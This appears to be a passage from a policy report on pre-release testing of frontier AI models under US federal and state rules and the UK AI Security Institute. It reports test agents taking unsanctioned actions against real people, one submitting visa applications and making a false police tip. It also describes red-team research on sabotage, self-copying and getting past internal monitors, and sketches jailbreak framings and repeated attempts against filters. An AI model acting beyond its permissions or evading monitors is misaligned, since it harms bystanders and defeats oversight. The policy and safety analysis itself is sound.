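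Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system. NIST has only a consulting role.

#### Measuring hacking skill and designating the model

The agencies first develop a classified benchmarking process to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and other officials. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to.

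A threshold based on capability has advantages over one based on computing power. It can cover a small model that hacks well and exclude a huge model that doesn't. Because the order requires the agencies to maintain the process as well as develop it, they can make the tests harder as attackers improve, without a new law or a public consultation. However, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) warned that the precise threshold may never become public, and advised companies whose models might qualify to ask the agencies. The table compares this threshold with the ones that the EU and the states use.

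| Rule | What brings a model under it | Can a developer tell before training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations in training | Usually |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Usually |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking skill above a classified threshold | No, it has to ask the government |

#### Access for up to 30 days

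The order then calls for the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The agencies must suitably protect confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against misuse by their own insiders.

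Latham & Watkins noted that the window for government access comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and the public release comes later. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical network-intrusion model plans to release it to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 May. The government could have access from 30 January. It could also keep testing in March and April if the developer agreed, but the order provides only for the period before 1 March.

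Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could offer a week and still be taking part. Even the full period, about 21 working days, is barely more than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an indicative minimum for most evaluations. The comparison is a little unfair to the US, because the EU figure includes time to design and debug a test, while the NSA can arrive with a benchmark it has already built. However, a benchmark measures a model's skill under fixed conditions, and searching for a previously unseen jailbreak takes longer.

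#### Early access for defenders

The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. A model that can break into networks can also find the weaknesses a criminal would use, and the networks' owners can repair them if they get the model before criminals do.

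The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The EU's rules treat a model's hacking skill chiefly as a risk that the developer must reduce. The order also treats it as a resource to give defenders before attackers get it, which is the most distinctive idea in the American approach. This works only if the head start is long enough for a small hospital to install the repairs, and the order does not set its length.

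#### No licence, and no test of safeguards

The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order gives the NSA no power to stop a release, even if the agency finds that the model can hack at an expert level. The administration has used other powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

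Section 3 is also narrower than CAISI's red teaming. The benchmark measures hacking capability, so a model with alarming skill in biology but little in computing could fall below the threshold. The text does not mention jailbreaks, filters or other safeguards, or some models' tendency to act against instructions. Government testers with a month's access could examine all of these, but the order leaves that to the framework.

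The Congressional Research Service said dangerous models could go undetected if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also said the review would make federal systems an attractive target for hackers, because they would hold sensitive details about many frontier models in one place. The order provides no new money for the work, so the agencies have to fund it from existing budgets.

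### The hidden framework and the Super Intelligence Force

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August the White House said that it had completed the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a White House official said talks about the next steps were under way.

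The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit, which Hale covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more generally to accepting high-stakes AI on faith in institutions.

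Secrecy about the benchmark questions follows from the case for classified testing. It is less clear why the whole framework must be secret, since the length of access, the protection of company data and the choice of partners reveal little about how to attack anything. Without access to the document, outsiders cannot tell whether testers in the American system must match a foreign intelligence service or only do a few automated runs.

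#### The accord of September

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to set up internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend). They also agreed to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to form a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports.

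Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord brings in Meta and moves the American position a little closer to the EU's, because both now expect outsiders to check a developer's work. But an audit can be very different from red teaming. An auditor may confirm that a company has a rule against agents entering other people's systems, trains its staff in the rule, and has someone review the logs. A red team would put an agent in a situation where breaking the rule is the easiest way to finish its job. Whether the accord leads to red teaming depends on what the companies ask their auditors to do.

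#### A task force with an unclear mandate

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

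The task force's first major intervention concerned models that misbehaved during testing. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model. On 9 October the task force said that companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and that the process was "not optional".

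Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) described this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* as a break with an approach that had been voluntary at least in name. The statement's legal basis is uncertain. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier companies and to their national security obligations, but cites no statute and names no penalty. It applies only after something has gone wrong, so a company that tests too little before release does not violate it. The administration could still put pressure on a company that ignored the statement, since the federal government is a large customer and has many other powers over business.

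#### Changes at CAISI

CAISI has meanwhile become much less stable. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, left after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, SecureWorld reported. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. In November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, and the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Members of Congress had begun asking in August about the missing reports. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its UK counterpart gets.

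Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan in October to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason. Some critics fear political interference with the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Because its budget is so small, extra money could make a large difference to how thoroughly it can attack a model.

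### NIST's guidance on misuse and benchmarks

NIST's guidance is the public part of the federal approach. It is advisory, and the two most relevant documents approach testing differently.

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers the risk that people will deliberately use a powerful general-purpose model to cause harm. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and took comments on the second until 15 March 2025. Executive Order 14110 had required NIST to write guidelines of this kind. Trump revoked the order a few days after the second draft appeared, so the draft no longer has its backing, though the process it describes is still sensible.

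The draft covers each stage of a model's life. A developer should anticipate how people might misuse the model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the weights from theft and measure the danger. It should then make sure the risk is under control before release, monitor for misuse afterwards and be open about what it found. Red teaming belongs mainly to the measuring stage, where it shows whether someone with bad intentions could get past the safeguards. Because the draft is about misuse by people, it offers little on testing whether an agent breaks its instructions while working for an honest user.

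The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. Marginal risk affects how much testing a model needs. If a model that is equally good at hacking is already free to download, jailbreaking a closed model adds little to what criminals can do, and a month of attacks on its safeguards may not be worth the effort. If the closed model is half a year ahead of anything else, the same jailbreak could do great harm. Developers can also abuse the idea, because each can point to the others' models and call its own contribution small while the total danger rises with every release.

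NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is a draft from January 2026, and comments on it closed on 31 March. It covers three stages of evaluation: deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Full reporting matters because scores depend on how the test was run. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model solved 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and another reports 60 per cent for a different model. The second laboratory may have allowed ten attempts at each task where the first allowed one. Unless both report their settings, a reader could wrongly conclude that the second model is more capable.

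AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which don't adapt to a refusal as an attacker would, so it is useful mainly for capability tests. AI 800-1 gives advice on attacking safeguards, but that advice is much more general. Neither document specifies a number of testers, a number of hours or a computing budget. NIST's two drafts of November 2026, on types of attack and on measuring uplift, add vocabulary and methods, but a developer would still have to decide for itself how much effort is enough.

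### What California and New York require developers to publish

Congress has not passed a law on testing before release, and states have acted instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. Its training-compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The EU's duty would cover the earlier example of a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but California's would not. Doubling both the model's parameters and its training data again would bring the total to 9.6 × 10²⁵, still just below California's threshold.

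The law places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the results. The table shows how much the law leaves developers to decide.

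| What a large developer must publish | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|
| How it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where the thresholds lie and which tests measure them |
| How it judges whether its safeguards are adequate before release | Who attacks the safeguards, with what tools and for how long |
| How it uses outside evaluators, and how far they were involved in assessing the new model | Whether outsiders get a major role or hardly any |
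| A summary of each new model's risk assessments and results | How much detail to include, and whether to show any raw test material |

A company can redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. This requirement covers unreleased models, which matters because developers often use their strongest models for their own research before releasing them.

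SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and that has one of a few listed causes. These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model escaping its developer's or user's control, and a cyber-attack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The cyber-attack clause doesn't seem to cover a criminal who directs the network-intrusion model step by step, although federal testers worry about this misuse most. Developers may well test for it anyway, but the law doesn't clearly require them to report the results.

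New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed went further than California's SB 53. It would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would replace its text with one based on SB 53. The amended law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The two states' testing requirements are similar, so a company that complies with one law will already meet most of the other's.

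*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may write bad methods into law, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own testing, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and allows public bodies to check their claims. A later law could use this information to set firmer rules. The report lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the questions California still has to settle, and concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

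SB 53 influences how much effort developers put into red teaming only by holding them to their own statements. A developer that breaks its own published framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised that ten experts would attack every new model's safeguards for a month, and it then sent two people for a week, the state's attorney general could sue. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, because an exact promise creates a legal risk that competitors can largely avoid by promising only "appropriate" red teaming.

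## The UK position: a government team that attacks models by agreement

The UK has no law on testing frontier models. Its government depends less than California's does on what developers publish about themselves, because it employs its own red team at AISI. Developers let AISI attack their models before release, AISI tells them what it found, and the developers decide what to change.

The British case starts from the rare skill needed to find flaws in a frontier model, which legal powers don't supply. A regulator could demand every test record from the developer of the hypothetical network-intrusion model and still not notice that the filters fail when a user spreads a request over several conversations. Someone has to think of that attack and try it. People who can do this can get well-paid jobs in industry, and a public body is more likely to attract them if it lets them work on unreleased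 models.

How much the testers learn depends partly on trust. As with the American agreements, the hope is that a developer will be more open with a partner than with a regulator. It may show unfinished safeguards, explain how its filters work and disclose weaknesses it already suspects. Testers who know how a filter works can go straight to its likely weak points. Because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, fixing a flaw before launch also protects people in countries without their own testers.

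Britain's position in the industry also favours testing by agreement. Firms based in the US and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The EU avoids this problem by regulating anyone who sells in its market. The British market is much smaller, so a developer that disliked the UK's terms could more easily launch there late or not at all.

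Parliament could give the same experts a legal right of access, so the point about their skill, though convincing, isn't an argument against legal powers. Defenders of the present system therefore have to show that AISI would lose more from developers being less open under compulsion than it would gain from guaranteed access. That is plausible, but hard to prove while no government has tried combining a team of this size with a legal right to test.

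### Staff, money and remit

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In May 2024 it had just over 30 technical staff. AISI also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, which matters for red teaming because an automated attack may need computing time for thousands of attempts. Another £15 million or more goes to outside researchers in grants.

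AISI's director is Henry de Zoete. Several of its senior people come from the companies whose models they test. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This background helps AISI understand how developers build models and where they cut corners. It also means that testers and developers often know each other, which a sceptic could reasonably consider a weakness in a body meant to find faults.

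The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s official purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has no power to approve or forbid anything, or to fine anyone. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two aims for AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI: to inform governments about the risks, and to help the developers strengthen their systems. These aims can conflict. A minister might want to know quickly about a serious weakness in a model, while the developer would prefer that as few people as possible know until it is fixed.

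### How a test becomes a repair

AISI can't test every model. In October 2024 it said it had concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general-purpose capability. New dangers are most likely to appear first in these models. However, AISI has to predict which models they will be, because nobody knows for certain how capable a model is until someone has tested it. AISI could also miss a smaller model with one dangerous speciality. It partly makes up for this by studying some specialised and open-weight models after their release.

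The AI Security Institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Since then it has made broader agreements with individual companies, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The table lists the institute's main areas of work, with examples from its index of publications.

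| Area | Question | Example of published work |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can a model help with cyber-attacks? | Tests in which Claude Mythos Preview improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks (spring 2026) |
| Chemistry and biology | Could a model help someone do dangerous science? | A study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information (October 2026) |
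| Autonomy | Can a model do AI research, copy itself or evade control? | RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills needed for self-copying (spring 2025) |
| Human influence | How could models change people's views? | Large experiments on persuasion, published in *Science* (December 2025) |
| Safeguards | How well do protective features prevent misuse? | Boundary Point Jailbreaking (February 2026) |
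| Alignment | How reliably does a model behave as intended? | Tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research (April 2026) |
| Control | Can people contain a model that misbehaves? | Attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally (July 2026) |

Most of this work tests capability, robustness or behaviour. Control research also tests the developer's own defences against its model. If the network-intrusion agent used the password it had been told to leave alone, a control test would examine whether the company's monitoring would catch it. The red team would look for ways to get such an action past the monitor.

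Because AISI tests models from many developers, it can also see trends that a developer testing only its own products would miss. Its December 2025 report found that models had begun to complete cyber tasks that normally require a person with at least ten years of experience. In 2023, they could complete only tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. These figures help a red team decide which tests have become too easy and which attackers to take seriously, but they go out of date quickly. By May 2026, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the rate of doubling had increased.

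AISI reports its findings directly to the developer. Suppose its testers find that the network-intrusion model gives forbidden help when a user writes the request as dialogue for a film. They would send the company the transcripts and explain how they found the trick. The company could then retrain its filter on similar requests and return the model for another attack. The second attack matters because the retrained filter may block requests written as film scripts but still allow those written as stage plays.

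The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes a similar flow of information, with findings feeding into "day-to-day engagement" with companies, national security partners and other governments. It says this work has strengthened safeguards in real systems and helped companies decide whether and how to release a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the department's annual accounts, which record that AISI identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. This is good evidence that the testers find things the developers missed, but it would be stronger if it showed how serious the weaknesses were and how many the companies fixed before launch.

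AISI's refusal to treat its results as safety certificates fits this way of working. A certificate would need a fixed pass-or-fail standard, and none exists for most of what AISI tests. It would also need to cover the product customers use, but AISI may have tested an early version that the developer later changed. A team that spent its limited time on hacking might have no findings on biology. If the government appeared to have approved a model, a company could also cite that approval after an accident, and officials would be under pressure to defend their earlier judgement instead of looking for what they missed.

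### Five steps for judging safeguards

AISI can attack only a few models itself, so it has also written guidance on how others should do the work. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published on 4 February 2025, covers safeguards against misuse. It sets out five steps for developers: saying what the safeguards must achieve, describing them, gathering evidence that they work, planning to reassess them, and judging whether all of this is enough.

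#### Stating what the safeguards must achieve

A requirement is useful only if a test could show that it was false, which rules out "our model resists jailbreaks". The developer of the network-intrusion model might instead write that a person without hacking experience, using ordinary paid accounts for up to two weeks, must not be able to get working help with breaking into a company network. Because this requirement specifies an attacker, a limit on effort and a harm, a red team can design a test that the safeguards could fail.

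It also matters that the developer writes the requirement before seeing the red team's results. Otherwise, a company that has already spent money on a launch will be tempted to look at what its red team achieved and decide that only a much stronger attacker would have counted.

#### Describing the safeguards

Next the developer describes all the safeguards that are meant to satisfy the requirement, including the procedure for banning users. Describing them together can expose a gap before anyone attacks the model. For example, if the company doesn't keep the conversations of its largest business customers, its account monitoring can't protect against a criminal who has stolen a login from one of them. Testers can also use the description to work out which safeguards they need to attack together and which they can attack separately.

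#### Gathering evidence

The developer then has to find out whether the safeguards meet the requirement. Red teaming is the most direct evidence, but other kinds help because each can miss things. A red team may find one clever attack and overlook a whole class of simple ones. An automated test can run through thousands of known harmful requests but won't come up with new methods of attack.

The measures need testing in combination because an attacker's chance of success depends on all of them. Suppose the filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests, and each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through. An attacker who sends 200 versions of a request has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If the company closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). With five accounts, the attacker gets 100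 attempts and the chance rises to about 63 per cent. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their odds may well be better. The ease of opening new accounts therefore matters about as much as the quality of the filter. Reporting only the filter's 99 per cent would make the safeguards look far stronger than they are.

#### Planning to reassess

Testing before launch covers the attacks known at the time, so the developer needs to decide in advance when it will test again and what would make it test sooner. For the network-intrusion model, sensible triggers would include a newly published attack technique, an upgrade that gives the model more tools, and signs from account monitoring that users are getting round the filter. The plan is most useful if it also names who can order a restriction when new results are bad, since a company with paying customers will find it harder to restrict the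 model than it would have before release.

#### Judging whether it is enough

Finally, someone has to compare the evidence and the plan with the original requirement and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. In the example, two weeks of failed attacks by experienced testers would support the claim about a novice fairly well, but two days of failed attacks by the staff who built the filter would not.

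In May 2025 AISI followed the principles with a worked example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It breaks a broad claim, such as "this model will not significantly increase cybercrime", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A critic can then dispute one part, such as the assumption that attackers won't open more than five accounts, without accepting or rejecting the whole argument.

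The five steps are more specific about safeguards than most of the EU's Code of Practice, and they make it difficult for a developer to rely on a single impressive number. They share the Code's main weakness, which is that the developer still decides what kind of attacker its safeguards must stop. A company can complete every step by defending against a weak attacker. AISI's testers can tell the company that this attacker is unrealistic, and they can mount stronger attacks themselves, but they can't make the company change its requirement.

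### Reporting weaknesses after release

After a model's release, some users will find jailbreaks and want to report them. Software companies have long handled similar reports about security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately, the company fixes it, and the details become public afterwards. Many companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, to encourage people to report flaws.

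In September 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which AISI describes as exploring how far computer security methods can help with generative AI. Comparing jailbreaks to ordinary software flaws is useful, but they differ in ways that make disclosure harder.

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, then check that the same attack no longer works. A jailbreak, however, exploits something the model learned in training, so blocking one wording may leave many others open. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so the person who found it has to decide whom to tell, and publishing isn't safe until the slowest company has responded. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a company may fail to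 reproduce a genuine jailbreak. A jailbreak's seriousness also depends on the model, since one that unlocks mediocre hacking advice this year could unlock expert help in next year's version.

Disclosure can still add a lot of testing at low cost. If 500 outsiders each spend four hours on a model, the developer gets 2,000 hours of testing, about a year's work for one full-time employee, from people with very different ideas about how to break it. Much of it will duplicate earlier attempts, and the developer needs staff who can sort the reports and act on the good ones. A developer that invites reports and then ignores them would be worse off, because frustrated researchers may publish what they found. Disclosure also cannot replace testing before release, especially for open-weight models.

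### Why AISI now looks at development too

The principles and the disclosure work mostly concern the misuse of released models. By autumn 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was also worried about harm before release. On 22 September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for building the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent and how it plans to develop them with industry.

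Its central observation is that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge "during AI development itself". A trade-press report, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), likewise describes gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models.

This changes when a red team needs to start. It made sense to check a chatbot that only produced text for danger at release, because hardly anyone except the developer's staff could use it before then. An agent can run programs, use the internet and work for hours without supervision, so it can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. Several agents did so in the summer of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents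 in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and that AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. A test scheduled for the month before release would come too late to prevent that kind of harm.

Developers also use unreleased models for their own work, including AI safety research. A model that did this research badly without being noticed could weaken the safeguards of later models, even if no customer ever used it. This is why AISI has tested whether models would sabotage safety research and has attacked the monitors that companies run internally. These tests are partly tests of the company's own practices, including which permissions it gives an agent, who reads the logs, and how fast somebody can stop a run. Testers can't learn much about these practices from a copy of the finished model, so AISI will have to ask companies for deeper access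 than it needs for a jailbreak test.

The October paper keeps to the voluntary approach. AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. It names CAISI, under its new title, among the technical authorities it has worked with. It hopes the best practice that comes out of the effort could later inform formal technical standards. That order is realistic, because nobody can write a precise standard for monitoring an AI agent during training until several companies have tried different methods and compared the results.

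Until such a standard exists and a law or contract refers to it, the companies that most need better controls are free to ignore the advice. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that insufficient controls on training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models were a critical gap in the UK's framework. AISI and the committee agree on much of the problem. The committee wants the government to fill the gap partly through legislation. Ministers promised binding requirements in 2024 for the few companies building the most powerful systems, but Parliament has not yet passed such a law.

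### What goodwill has and hasn't secured

The main criticism of the British system is that a company can end it by declining to send its next model. This worry was largely theoretical until September 2026, when Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of its new model, Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the evaluation of an Anthropic model before release.

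On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official said this was "because they're American companies", and that Washington wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story covered in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

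Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted at least 32 days if counted from 9 September, when Kelly reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. That is a long time in this field, because at the pace of improvement AISI has measured on cyber tasks, a team that misses one generation of models has to guess which of its tests and attacks are still relevant.

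The episode shows how fragile the access is, but it gives only limited support to the case for a legal duty. The US government had asked Anthropic to wait, so a British statute would have left the company caught between two governments. A British rule tied to the domestic market, as the EU's is, might not have applied, because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. A legal right of access would help much more against a developer that sells its model in the UK and refuses testing for its own reasons.

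Even so, in under three years of testing models before release, AISI has gained access to models from several leading developers, found dozens of weaknesses and built a team that few governments could match. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Dependence on goodwill hasn't obviously made AISI timid. On 28 September, while the White House request still stood, it published its finding about unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though it could have waited if it had been anxious to please OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell whether it has held back other findings.

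Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should prepare for less certain early access to models. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers, set requirements for checking AI used in critical infrastructure, and research problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. This work would be useful and would not depend on cooperation from the US government or American AI companies. But they also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. Another difficulty is that much of AISI's value to other testers comes from its experience of attacking the newest models. If it lost that experience, its advice would soon become less useful.

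The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments of safety differ, which is a more serious weakness for red teaming than the loss of access. AISI could receive a model on time and find a universal jailbreak in a week, and the developer could still launch it. The published count of vulnerabilities doesn't show whether this has ever happened. Each year, AISI could report how many serious weaknesses it had found before release and how many remained at launch, without naming a company or describing an attack. That would give Parliament a much better basis for deciding whether voluntary cooperation is enough.

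## How the three systems share, duplicate and obstruct testing

A developer that sells worldwide deals with all three systems, usually in the same few months and with the same few specialists. Some of the overlap is useful, because two teams that test a model separately can catch each other's mistakes. Some only repeats work another government has already done. Sometimes one government obstructs another's testing, as the US did with AISI's in September 2026.

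### One model, three sets of dates

Suppose the developer of the network-intrusion model is a large Californian company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has testing agreements with CAISI and AISI. On 1 September 2026 it decides to train the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both the EU and California thresholds. It plans to give a group of American banks and hospitals access to the finished model on 1 March 2027, and to sell access in the US, the UK and the EU from 1 May. It will keep the weights private.

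| Date | What the developer must do | What governments ask it to do |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 September 2026 | Notify the European Commission that the model will cross the EU threshold | Nothing yet |
| Autumn and winter | Test the model and its safeguards for the EU, and follow the safety framework it has published under California's law | Give CAISI and AISI early versions, on dates it agrees with each |
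| 1 January 2027 | Have a published framework that also satisfies New York's new law | Nothing new |
| 30 January | Nothing new | Open the model to federal tests of its hacking skill, for up to 30 days |
| 1 March, release to partners | Probably publish California's report on the model, since the partners will be using it | Choose the partners together with the federal government |
| 1 May, public release | Send the AI Office the Model Report, with any outside evaluations | Fix the weaknesses that CAISI and AISI found |
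| By 1 November | Update the Model Report | Keep giving both institutes access for new tests |

Every duty in the table comes from the EU or an American state. The UK and the US federal government only make requests.

To meet the EU's dates, the developer has to start looking for an outside evaluator by early March if it uses a public call of 20 business days and the tests then take another 20. If one of the banks that get the model on 1 March were in Frankfurt, the model would probably count as being on the EU market from that day, and the search would have to start by 4 January.

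The federal request on 30 January depends on the weights staying private, because the federal review applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), which cites Axios. If the developer planned to publish the weights, it would still have to give the EU a full report, but it would fall outside the American review. This exemption is odd because nobody can recall published weights. Its defenders could answer that open models have trailed closed ones by some months, so officials will usually have tested a stronger model already.

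Capability results are the easiest evidence to reuse. The developer can run the intrusion test once with the safeguards off and put the scores, settings and sample transcripts in its Model Report. It can then summarise them for California and give the same file to AISI and CAISI, so that their staff can start with harder tests. The Model Report can also include a written report from AISI. AISI would probably meet the Code's conditions on independence, but if its report covered only hacking, the developer would still have to look for evaluators for the other three risks the Code specifies.

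Safeguard results go out of date faster than capability results. If AISI finds a jailbreak in March and the developer retrains its filter in April, the March results describe a version that won't be released. The capability results would still hold, because a new filter doesn't change what the underlying model can do.

A developer may be unable to reuse the US federal hacking test in the EU. The agencies don't have to share their assessment with the developer, and even if they did, the developer couldn't send classified results to the EU's AI Office. It might therefore have to pay for a second test that it can show to the office, even if the federal test was the most expert available.

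### The joint British and American tests

The UK and the US have gone furthest in sharing testing. In April 2024 their two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). That June, AISI tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its US counterpart, as IT Pro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reported. The US institute did not have to repeat the test, but it had to rely on AISI's methods.

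In the autumn the institutes began testing the same models side by side. They examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and then OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The table compares the findings in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are the scores of the best comparison model.

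| Test | Who ran it | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Apprentice-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
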